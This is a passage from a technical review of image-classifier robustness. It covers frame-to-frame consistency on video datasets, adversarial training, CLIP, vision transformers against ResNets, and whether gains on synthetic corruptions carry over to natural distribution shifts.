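| Fox | fox | fox | fox | sheep | fox | right | wrong |
| Zebra | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | wrong | wrong |
| Bear | bear | bear | bear | bear | (rejected) | right | right |

Accuracy falls from 75% on the anchors to 50% under pm-2 because of one wrong frame. The zebra clip gets no credit even though the classifier's answer never changes, because that answer is wrong and pm-k measures correctness as well as consistency.

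Rare errors can lower this metric a lot. If a network had an independent 1% chance of error on each of 20 neighbouring frames, it would fail on 18% of the clips whose anchor frame it classified correctly. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same clips, which makes the drop smaller.

### The drop in accuracy

The table shows results for representative models with k = 10. Each model is a ResNet-50 unless its row names another network. Fine-tuning here means further training on frames from the same video collection.

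| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchor → worst frame (%) | Drop | YTBB-Robust: anchor → worst frame (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 67.5 → 52.5 | 15.0 | 57.0 → 43.8 | 13.2 |
| Trained on JPEG-compressed images | 68.8 → 53.2 | 15.6 | 62.3 → 45.7 | 16.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 | 54.3 → 40.8 | 13.5 | 53.6 → 43.2 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuned on video | 80.8 → 65.7 | 15.1 | 91.4 → 82.0 | 9.4 |
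| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8 → 70.2 | 14.6 | 92.9 → 84.7 | 8.2 |
| CLIP, without fine-tuning | 95.3 → 89.2 | 6.1 | 95.2 → 88.5 | 6.7 |

The abstract gives median drops of 16 and 10 points on the two sets. The full list of models in the 2019 version gives medians of about 17 and 15, so the abstract's figure of 10 appears too low. Accuracy on the worst frame rises roughly linearly with accuracy on the anchor frames, as in the comparisons between photograph collections.

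Shankar and colleagues also tested several explanations that would make the drop less worrying:

- **Frames that really differ.** Without the human review, the drop for the fine-tuned ResNet-152 would have been only one or two points larger, so a few dissimilar pairs that the annotators overlooked could not account for much of it.
- **Mismatched categories.** The team had to map ImageNet's narrow classes to the broader video ones, but a ResNet-50 trained directly on the 30 broad classes of ImageNet-Vid still fell from 61.0% to 44.9%.
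- **A few difficult classes.** For the fine-tuned ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the median drop within a class was 14.0 points, close to the overall drop.
- **Video compression.** Compressed video stores some frames in full and others as changes from neighbouring frames. Leaving out each type of frame in turn gave drops of 10.2 to 14.4 points, compared with 14.6 for all frames.

The compression test is the least conclusive. The 10.2-point result comes from only 415 anchors, and removing frames also gives a network fewer chances to make a mistake. Still, most of the drop remains in every version of the test.

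Small changes between frames also hurt object detectors, which must draw a box around each object as well as name it. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which depends on both tasks. When the team replaced each anchor frame with the neighbouring frame on which the detector did worst, the three detectors lost 12.5 to 15.7 points of mAP on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They still lost 10.6 to 12.4 points when the team ignored the names and scored only the boxes, so the changes affect how well detectors locate objects as well as how well they name them.

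### Colour changes as a substitute for video

In another study from the same year, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, used a milder measure on Youtube-BB. They took the anchors that a model classified correctly and asked how often it was also right on a neighbouring frame:

R(f) = P( f(neighbour) = y | f(anchor) = y ).

In the example with four clips, the classifier gets three anchors right, along with 10 of their 11 approved neighbours, for a score of 91%. Shankar's team notes that, by this kind of measure, the best models in the Gu study lose only about 3% over 0.3 seconds. The pm-10 drops are much larger mostly because the metric is different. Pm-k counts ten wrong frames as one failure if they all belong to one clip, but as ten failures if they belong to ten clips. The average over frames is the same in both cases.

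Gu and colleagues trained each of 12 network architectures twice on the video task, once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights. They compared the 24 models' robustness to changes between video frames with their robustness to ten synthetic distortions. The correlation was 0.97 for small sideways shifts of the image, 0.96 for saturation, 0.95 for hue and 0.93 for brightness. It was much lower for Gaussian noise (0.65) and JPEG compression (0.40), and slightly negative for pixelation. They concluded that researchers without suitable video could test with colour changes and small shifts instead.

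Taori and colleagues replied that accuracy could explain the correlation. A more accurate model is more likely to classify the neighbouring frame correctly, even among clips whose anchor frame it got right, and more likely to classify an image correctly after a change of colour. The two kinds of robustness would then rise together across models even if neither affected the other.

The data from the Gu study fit this explanation well. All 12 models that started from ImageNet weights were more accurate than any of the 12 trained from scratch, so anything that improves with accuracy would separate the two groups. Gu and colleagues also found that accuracy correlated with robustness to changes in saturation, hue and brightness, but not with robustness to noise. More accurate models therefore did better on the colour changes that best predicted video robustness.

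When Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness instead, the correlations for brightness and saturation fell to between 0.15 and 0.38 on the worst-frame tests. Their saturation-trained ResNet-50 is a direct test of cause and effect. Its accuracy still dropped by 18% on the video test, which is too close to the 19% drop for a baseline network to count as an improvement.

This is strong evidence against using saturation as a substitute for video, though it comes from one network and does not test hue or sideways shifts. The two teams also prepared their data differently. Gu and colleagues did not have people check that the frames looked alike, and they trained their models on video, while most of the models in the Taori study were trained only on photographs.

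Gu and colleagues also tested six training techniques for improving robustness, including weight decay, label smoothing and a form of adversarial training, with 25 settings of each. None helped all 12 architectures, and the reported gains for particular networks were between 0.8% and 1.3%.

### Adversarial training on the worst frames

Unlike training on altered colours, adversarial training raises effective robustness to small changes between video frames. Taori and colleagues measured this relative to accuracy on the anchor frames rather than on ImageNet.

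| Average for lp-robust models | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, all architectures | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| ρ, ResNet-50s only | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| τ, ResNet-50s only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

As on renditions, ρ and τ differ because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, which here means accuracy on the anchor frames. If the plain ResNet-50 lies on the line, the ResNet-50 rows imply that this drop should lower accuracy on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust by 12.8 points. The robust networks lose 8.5 points, so they recover 4.3. On YTBB-Robust, the expected loss is only 4.6 points, and they recover 3.9.

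The loss is probably smaller on YTBB-Robust because some of these networks already do better than expected on its anchor frames. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s have a ρ of 6.4 there, measured against ImageNet accuracy. A few lp-robust ResNet-50s have a positive τ on the worst frames of YTBB-Robust, but none does on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

In the Shankar study, the adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 has a smaller drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust than the plain ResNet-50, and its worst-frame accuracy is about three points higher than that of other models with similar accuracy on the anchors. But those other models are weak. VGG-11, a much older and simpler network, scores 57.3% on the anchors and 41.3% on the worst frames, slightly more than the robust network on both. Two plain ResNeXt-101s each score about 73% on the anchors and 57% on the worst frames. When they classify a clip's anchor correctly,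 they also classify its worst frame correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the robust network.

It is unclear why adversarial training helps at all here, because neighbouring frames differ by far more than the perturbations it uses. Gu and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of frames a fifteenth of a second apart. The largest change to any pixel value in a pair averaged 213 on the scale from 0 to 255. Among pairs where a model went from right to wrong, fewer than 0.01% had no pixel value change by more than 16, a generous limit for an adversarial attack.

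The largest change may overstate the difference between frames, since an edge that moves by one pixel can produce it. Many wrong answers may come from fainter changes spread over the whole image, which adversarial training would help with. Consistent with this idea, the Taori study found that effective robustness to PGD attacks correlates with effective robustness on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.84) and YTBB-Robust (0.70). But training on JPEG compression or random noise also exposes a network to faint changes across the image, and in the Shankar study it did not reduce the drop in accuracy.

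Training directly on the worst frames shrank the drop in accuracy but left the model much less accurate. For the final version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid with a loss that uses only the neighbouring frame with the highest loss, much as adversarial training uses only the worst case. The model scored 36.2% on the anchors and 29.8% on the worst frames, a drop of 6.4 points. Another ResNet-50, trained on images with altered contrast, scored a similar 38.3% on the anchors but only 23.3% on the worst frames, so the new loss probably did raise effective robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same videos reached 65.7% on the worst frames, more than twice the 29.8% reached with the new loss.

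### NoisyStudent and CLIP

Among the models trained on extra data, Taori and colleagues found that only NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on the worst frames. NoisyStudent is a large EfficientNet trained partly on labels that another network had assigned to unlabelled photographs. Its ρ is 2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. The first is within the margin of error for a set of 1,109 anchors, but the second is well outside it. Taori and colleagues suggest that training on assigned labels may be responsible, since other researchers had found that it also helps against adversarial attacks. With only one such model, they could not separate the effect of the assigned labels from the effects of model size and extra data.

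CLIP has the highest accuracy in the Shankar study on both anchor frames and worst frames. Its accuracy drops by 6.1 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, less than half the ImageNet ResNet-50's drop, and by 6.7 points on the second dataset, about half the ResNet-50's drop. Shankar and colleagues call CLIP significantly more robust than the other models. However, drops in percentage points tend to be smaller for models close to 100% accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, CLIP's error rate more than doubles, from 4.7% to 10.8%, while the ResNet-50's rises by less than half, from 32.5% to 47.5%.

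On the logit scale, CLIP's accuracy falls by 0.90 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.95 on YTBB-Robust, compared with 0.63 and 0.53 for the ResNet-50. No standard model comes near CLIP's accuracy on these anchor frames, so the line's prediction there is uncertain, but CLIP's small drops in accuracy are not good evidence of effective robustness. CLIP is still the best of these models for classifying video frames because it makes the fewest mistakes on the worst frames.

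### Other measures of consistency

More recent work on video often measures the stability of a model's output separately from its accuracy. *Instant Video Models* (2025) defines stability by the average difference between a model's outputs on adjacent frames, where smaller differences mean higher stability. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) uses a similar measure for models that label every pixel. It counts how many of the pixels whose true label stays the same over several frames also keep the same predicted label. The classifier that labeled the zebra a horse in every frame would score perfectly on that clip by either measure, so these scores need to be reported with accuracy.

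*What's the Catch?* (2026) tests almost the opposite ability in vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Its benchmark, TimeCatch, swaps two consecutive frames in a sequence and tests whether the model can detect that something is wrong. In the main tests, the models generally did little better than chance, although they consistently detected when random noise replaced a whole frame. Detecting a swap requires sensitivity to small differences between frames, but a classifier can do well on pm-k by ignoring them. Poor results on TimeCatch therefore do not imply that these models would change their labels from frame to frame.

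## Architecture, from convolutional variants to vision transformers

The standard models in the 2020 study by Taori and colleagues cover many architectures, yet nearly all lie within about one point of the ImageNetV2 line. Better architectures score higher on new photographs, but the team concludes that changing the architecture adds little robustness beyond what the higher accuracy predicts.

These are all convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Researchers have since tested convolutional networks with built-in robustness features, as well as vision transformers, which use few or no convolutions.

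### Anti-aliased pooling

Anti-aliasing is the only architectural change represented by many models in the 2020 study. It addresses a weakness in a common way that convolutional networks reduce resolution, which is to keep every second value. If a row of feature values is 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, keeping the first, third and fifth gives 0, 8, 0. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, and the network keeps 0, 0, 0, losing the feature.

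Anti-aliased pooling blurs the row first, for example by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The two rows become 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. The network now keeps 0, 4, 0 from the first and 0, 2, 2 from the second, so the feature is still present after the shift.

On ImageNetV2, the three anti-aliased ResNet-50s have ρ values of −0.25, −0.12 and −0.53. These are slightly higher than the plain ResNet-50's −0.77 but within the ordinary range, since other plain ResNet-50s in the study reach +0.31. The anti-aliased networks also did not stand out on small movements between video frames, where anti-aliasing might be expected to help most.

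### Rotation-equivariant networks

A network can also have a symmetry built into all its layers. In a rotation-equivariant network, turning the image by 90° rearranges the internal features in a known way, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation of a pattern separately.

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built such a version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. ConvNeXt-C4 is exactly equivariant to quarter-turns and has a sixth as many parameters as the original. When they trained both from scratch on nine datasets, ConvNeXt-C4 was more accurate on all nine, by 10.3 points on average.

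They also tested three of these pairs of networks on shifted data. The leads below are in percentage points.

| Training data → shifted test data | Lead on the original dataset | Lead on the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets → Tsinghua Dogs | +15.22 | +15.26 |
| PCam tissue images → Camelyon17, other slides | +1.85 | +2.25 |
| SUN397 scenes → Places365 | +2.74 | +1.49 |

The equivariant network leads by about as much on shifted data as on the original data. Hölzl and colleagues did not fit a trend to standard models, so ρ is unknown, but an ordinary network with the same accuracy might have done as well on the shifted data.

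The advantage also shrank by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in the number of training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. After training on ImageNet, the plain ConvNeXt was 4.45 points ahead on ImageNetV2. Extending the line to ImageNet's 1.2 million images would put the plain network about six points ahead on ordinary accuracy, enough to explain its lead on ImageNetV2. However, this extrapolates well beyond the nine datasets.

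Hölzl and colleagues found that equivariance gave the largest gain, 27.9 points, on photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always upright. The gain was smallest on the PCam tissue images, which have no natural orientation, so there was no sign that equivariance helps most where orientation is irrelevant. They conclude that equivariance makes up for scarce data. A rotation-equivariant transformer gave broadly similar results.

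### How a vision transformer processes an image

The transformer was originally an architecture for language. The Vision Transformer (ViT) applies it to images in four steps:

1. Cut the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 576 of them.
2. Turn each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, and add one extra vector called the class token.
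3. Pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between the vectors, and a small network then processes each vector separately.
4. Compute the label from the final class token.

Self-attention computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V.

The queries Q, keys K and values V are learned linear transformations of the vectors, and d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ gives scores for how relevant each patch is to each other patch. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each patch receives the weighted average of the values. For example, if a patch drew on only two others, with scores of 2 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12.

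A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values, so distant parts of an image affect each other only after several layers. Self-attention can connect them in the first layer. But a transformer has to learn that nearby pixels tend to belong together, which is why early ones needed very large training sets to compete with convolutional networks.

### Why early comparisons misled

In 2021, several teams reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that these comparisons were unfair. The comparisons typically set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a ViT-B with 86 million. The models often also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation.

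In their own comparison, Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S, a small transformer with 22 million parameters, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. The two models reached almost identical accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. Their training recipes still differed at first because DeiT-S overfits without strong augmentation, so Bai and colleagues varied the ResNet's recipe one part at a time.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021), one of the studies they criticised, compared ViTs with ResNets of up to 965 million parameters. The models were pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or Google's JFT-300M, then fine-tuned on ImageNet, so one can pair networks with the same pretraining data and nearly the same accuracy, though not the same training recipe.

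The table shows five such pairs, with the ResNet's accuracy first and the transformer's second. The "x3" in a ResNet's name means its layers are three times as wide as usual, and the "/16" in a ViT's name is the width of its patches in pixels.

| Pretraining | ResNet / transformer | ImageNet (%) | Corrupted images (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50x1 / ViT-L/16 | 76.8 / 76.5 | 46.1 / 49.3 | 21.5 / 17.9 | 4.2 / 6.7 |
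| ImageNet | 101x1 / ViT-B/16 | 78.0 / 77.9 | 50.2 / 52.2 | 23.0 / 21.9 | 6.3 / 7.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 50x3 / ViT-B/16 | 84.1 / 84.0 | 59.9 / 65.8 | 34.0 / 38.0 | 20.4 / 26.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | 152x4 / ViT-L/16 | 84.8 / 85.1 | 65.3 / 70.0 | 39.7 / 40.6 | 30.0 / 28.1 |
| JFT-300M | 152x4 / ViT-L/16 | 87.3 / 87.1 | 73.4 / 76.1 | 68.5 / 65.3 | 51.2 / 44.0 |

### Adversarial attacks

Transformers have no clear advantage against adversarial attacks once training is comparable. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with eight steps of PGD, changing no pixel value by more than one brightness level. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the transformers kept 13% to 17% accuracy and the ResNets 2% to 11%. With JFT pretraining, the transformers matched the ResNets or trailed them by a few points. Perturbations made for one kind of network rarely fooled the other, so the two kinds have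 different weaknesses.

Neither kind resists larger attacks without adversarial training. Bai and colleagues found that a limit of 4/255 reduced both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 to 0%. After adversarial training, the transformer at first seemed more robust:

| Adversarially trained network | Unaltered images (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
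| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

ResNets normally use the activation function ReLU, while transformers use GELU. A network applies its activation function to its internal values between layers. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner, while GELU follows a smooth curve. Replacing ReLU with GELU was enough to make a ResNet as robust as a transformer, apparently because adversarial training works better with a smooth function.

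Training also explained a much larger gap, under an attack that covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which also pastes patches from other images into training images. Adding CutMix alone to the ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy under the attack to 49.1%.

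### Corrupted and stylised images

The transformers' advantage is more consistent on corrupted images. In all five pairs above, the transformer is ahead by two to six points at nearly equal ImageNet accuracy.

Bai and colleagues found the same with ImageNet training alone. In the next table, corruption error is measured relative to AlexNet's, and lower is better. The "best" ResNet-50 recipe is the one that did best on the three shifted test sets.

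| Network | ImageNet (%) | Corruption error | Stylised images (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained for 100 epochs* | | | | |
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 75.7 | 52.3 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| *Trained for 300 epochs* | | | | |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 45.8 | 11.9 | 17.6 |
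| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 42.8 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 40.8 | 13.6 | 23.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 38.0 | 17.9 | 27.9 |

A better training recipe cut the ResNet-50's disadvantage in corruption error from 9.9 points to 4.3, but nothing the team tried eliminated it. In the longer runs, the transformers still had about three points lower corruption error than the ResNets, even though the ResNets were slightly more accurate on ImageNet and the ResNet-101 was twice the size.

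The transformers' lead on stylised images suggests that they rely less on texture. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches classified 40% by shape, compared with 24% for a ResNet-50. But the result depended heavily on patch size, and the figure for a ViT-L with 16-pixel patches was only 23%.

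In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) also found that transformers handled most corruptions better, but not strong changes of contrast. They compared ViTs with BiT, the same family of enlarged ResNets that Bhojanapalli and colleagues used, after pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

### Natural shifts

Results on unmodified images are much less consistent. In the five matched pairs, the transformer is ahead on the renditions of ImageNet-R only twice, by 4.0 and 1.0 points, and the ResNet leads the other three by 1.1 to 3.6 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues emphasise that transformers overtake ResNets once the pretraining set is large enough, but they compare networks of similar size. When the networks are matched on accuracy instead, the JFT-trained ResNet is 3.2 points better on renditions, though it has three times as many parameters as the transformer.

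Transformers' most striking results are on ImageNet-A, but these results are also the least reliable. The dataset's creators filtered it with a ResNet-50, so the images may be harder for ResNets by design, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues note. This bias should be strongest for the ResNet-50 itself, the main convolutional network in the study by Bai and colleagues.

Their figures fit this explanation. DeiT-S leads the ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A and the best ResNet-50 by 5.9, but in the longer runs it leads ResNet-101 by only 1.6. DeiT-B still leads ResNet-200 by 4.1 points, so the bias may not explain everything. In the matched pairs from the other study, the transformer ranges from 6.3 points ahead to 7.2 points behind.

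Paul and Chen report a far larger difference. ViT-L/16 scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times as much as a BiT network with nearly the same published ImageNet accuracy, which would put BiT at about 6.5%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got 28.1% and 25.0% for what appear to be the same transformer and BiT network.

Paul and Chen's settings may have hurt BiT's performance. They took their ImageNet accuracies from earlier papers, which put BiT and the transformer less than half a percentage point apart. But when they ran both networks on 1,000 unaltered ImageNet images for another experiment, BiT scored 79% and the transformer 83%. If BiT was not working properly, their other comparisons probably also exaggerate the transformer's advantage.

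### Is self-attention responsible?

Bai and colleagues attribute the transformers' remaining advantage to their self-attention-like design, citing experiments in which they trained each kind of network to reproduce the other's predictions. A ResNet-50 trained on DeiT-S's predictions came within 0.1 points of DeiT-S's ImageNet accuracy but scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 12.2% for DeiT-S. A DeiT-S trained on a ResNet-50's predictions scored 10.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 4.5% for that ResNet-50. The results on corrupted and stylised images followed the same pattern.

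This is good evidence that the advantage comes from the architecture and not just from training. It doesn't show that self-attention is the cause, because transformers also differ from ResNets in their patches, activation functions and normalisation layers. The team also built a hybrid with transformer layers on top of a small ResNet. It beat a ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on stylised images, but it also differed from the ResNet-50 in several of these features at once.

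Paul and Chen tested convolutional networks with simpler attention modules. An EfficientNetV2 with one such module scored 32.7% on ImageNet-R. A small ViT, also trained only on ImageNet, scored 26.1%, barely more than a plain ResNet-50 at 25.3%. They don't give ImageNet accuracies alongside these scores, so the EfficientNet's lead may only mean that it is a better classifier.

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, examined attention more directly, though only within transformers. He trained small ViTs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to copy a pretrained teacher's attention maps, which record how much each image patch draws on every other, but the students had to learn their own features. Earlier work had found that such students nearly match fine-tuned models in ordinary accuracy but do worse under distribution shift.

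The students copied the teacher's attention almost perfectly, coming on average 97 times closer to it than models fine-tuned from the teacher's own weights. They still did worse under shift at first, but the gap fell below his threshold in two of three runs once training finished its full schedule. He then added a penalty that made patches attend to more varied parts of the image, which changed the attention maps considerably but had no detectable effect on robustness at equal accuracy. He concludes that the shortfall probably lies in the learned features.

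Ponnock also uses the term "effective robustness" for a different quantity, accuracy under shift divided by accuracy on the original test set. This ratio rises with ordinary accuracy even for models exactly on the trend, which all have a ρ of zero. For example, the straight-line formula for ImageNetV2 predicts 46.4% for a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a ratio of 0.77, and 68.6% for a model with 80%, a ratio of 0.86.

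One of Ponnock's results depends on the definition used. The ratio rose steadily the longer a student trained, with a correlation of 0.978, but the trend turned negative when he recalculated the figures as distance from a fitted baseline. His comparisons at equal accuracy are unaffected, because both definitions then rank models in the same order.

### What architecture adds at equal accuracy

With equal ImageNet accuracy and the same pretraining data, transformers score a few points higher than ResNets on corrupted images. They have no reliable advantage on natural distribution shifts, and their advantage against adversarial attacks mostly disappears when both are trained the same way.

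None of the three 2021 comparisons included ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, the two natural test sets closest to ordinary use, so they cannot show whether transformers lie above the line there. Their convolutional networks were also mainly ResNets, a design published in 2016. Hölzl and colleagues report that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, rivals transformers in ordinary accuracy. Some of the transformers' lead on corrupted images may therefore reflect the age of the ResNet design rather than a weakness of convolution itself.

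## Why gains on synthetic corruptions did not carry over

Vision transformers, AugMix, DeepAugment and training with random noise all help more on corrupted images than on new photographs. Taori and colleagues used their 204 models to test whether models that beat the trend on a synthetic shift also tend to beat it on a natural one.

If gains on synthetic corruptions carried over to new photographs, researchers could save a lot of work. A short program can blur 50,000 images, while a new set of photographs like ImageNetV2 takes a long time to collect and has to be reviewed repeatedly by hand.

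### Correlating two kinds of effective robustness

Because ordinary accuracy affects both kinds of test, the team compared effective robustness instead of raw scores:

1. Compute the effective robustness of every non-standard model on the synthetic shift. Call it sᵢ for model i.
2. Do the same for a natural shift, with its own line, to get nᵢ.
3. Correlate s with n across these models.

The last step uses the Pearson correlation,

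r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(nᵢ − n̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(nᵢ − n̄)² ),

where s̄ and n̄ are averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for.

On ImageNetV2, effective robustness had a correlation (r) of 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with average accuracy under PGD attacks. Accuracy on corrupted images therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in effective robustness, and even this weak relationship may be due to chance. With 116 independent models and no true correlation, r would usually fall between −0.18 and 0.18, but many of these models are closely related, which makes larger chance correlations more likely.

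A low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the ρ values being predicted varied little. For non-standard models on ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues list values from only −1.35 to +2.09, and sampling error may explain much of that spread. The networks with the largest gains on corruptions provide more direct evidence that such gains did not carry over.

| Network and training | ρ on ImageNet-C corruptions | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
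|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | +14.2 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, four of the corruptions themselves | +13.3 | +0.05 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment with AugMix | +13.2 | +0.25 |

If even a tenth of these gains had carried over, all three networks would be more than a point above the ImageNetV2 line.

### Which corruptions predict which shifts

The team also computed r for each synthetic test separately, because an average over many corruptions could hide a few that predict natural robustness. The table shows a selection. "Saved" marks the JPEG files of ImageNet-C, and the two video columns use ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

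| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video, anchor frames | Video, worst frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions, average | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| PGD attacks, average | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness, saved | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Brightness, in memory | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Saturation, saved | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
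| Gaussian blur, saved | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian noise, saved | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| JPEG compression, saved | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Contrast, saved | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 | 0.15 |
| Fog, saved | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

No synthetic test predicts results well on every natural dataset. Brightness and saturation are the best predictors for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but they are poor predictors for the worst video frames in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where PGD attacks and JPEG compression predict best. The pattern is much the same for YTBB-Robust, the other video dataset. None of the synthetic tests predicts results on ImageNet-A.

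The highest correlations for ImageNetV2 also look unreliable. Brightness has an r of 0.56 when the test uses the saved files, but 0.34 when the team's own code brightens the images in memory. On ObjectNet, r drops from 0.48 to 0.11. Some of the correlation seems to come from how the files were prepared, not from brightness. The full table has 301 correlations between single synthetic tests and natural shifts, and the highest of so many will overstate the true relationship.

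### Training on the corruptions that predict best

Training a ResNet-50 on brightness changes did not measurably raise its ρ on ImageNetV2, although it should have if robustness to those changes made a network more robust to new photographs. The brightness-trained network has a ρ of −0.28 and the saturation-trained one −0.27, compared with −0.36 for a plain ResNet-50 trained by the same team. Both differences are less than a tenth of a point, which is far too small to measure.

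Taori and colleagues say the same of Gaussian and defocus blur, but they have little evidence for it. Their list of models has no ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian blur, and the one trained on defocus blur reached only 31.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

Something else must then produce the correlation. Extra training data is a plausible cause, since 30 of the 116 models have it and they account for most of the highest ρ values on ImageNetV2. If these models are also unusually robust to brightened images, the two kinds of robustness will be correlated even though neither causes the other. The same objection refuted the claim by Gu and colleagues that colour changes could substitute for video.

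The 0.84 correlation for PGD attacks and worst video frames probably also reflects one group of models, since the team found it mainly among adversarially trained networks. A causal link is more plausible here, because adversarial training itself raises effective robustness on those frames.

### How little one corruption teaches about the others

The benefits of corruption training are narrow even within the synthetic tests. The team trained 13 ResNet-50s, each on a single corruption. The next table shows their average scores over all the corruptions, including the one each was trained on. The plain network scored 42.1%.

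| Training corruption | Average over all corruptions (%) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.6 |
| Brightness | 43.9 |
| Spatter | 42.8 |
| Saturation | 42.4 |
| Frost | 42.4 |
| JPEG compression | 41.8 |
| Contrast | 40.9 |
| Pixelation | 39.6 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 |
| Fog | 37.9 |
| Zoom blur | 33.3 |
| Greyscale | 28.3 |
| Defocus blur | 18.2 |

Eight of the 13 networks did worse on average than the network with no corruption training. If training on fog doesn't help a network handle other kinds of image damage, it is unlikely to help with a different set of photographs.

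Training on many corruptions at once works better. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) held out one corruption at a time on CIFAR-10 and trained on the others. Accuracy on the held-out corruption was higher than with ordinary training in 12 of 13 cases. For example, it rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. But impulse noise closely resembles some of the training corruptions, such as shot noise and speckle noise, and the differences found in new photographs may not resemble any of them.

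### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues studied why training with noise helps against some corruptions and hurts against others. Their explanation uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine detail.

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, they added one wave at a time to the test images:

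X′ = X + r · v · U.

X is the image, U is a single wave pattern with norm 1, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. Recording the error rate for each wave gives a map of the frequencies to which the network is sensitive. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations made far fewer errors on high-frequency waves, but more on the very lowest frequencies.

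The corruptions also differ in which spatial frequencies they affect. Noise has far more high-frequency content (fine detail) than a photograph, and blur removes such content. Fog and lower contrast mainly change the broad pattern of light. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail should therefore do better on noise and blur and worse on fog and lower contrast.

The team's ResNet-50 results on ImageNet match the prediction. Two of the models receive only filtered images, with high frequencies removed for one and low frequencies removed for the other. All figures are accuracies in percent.

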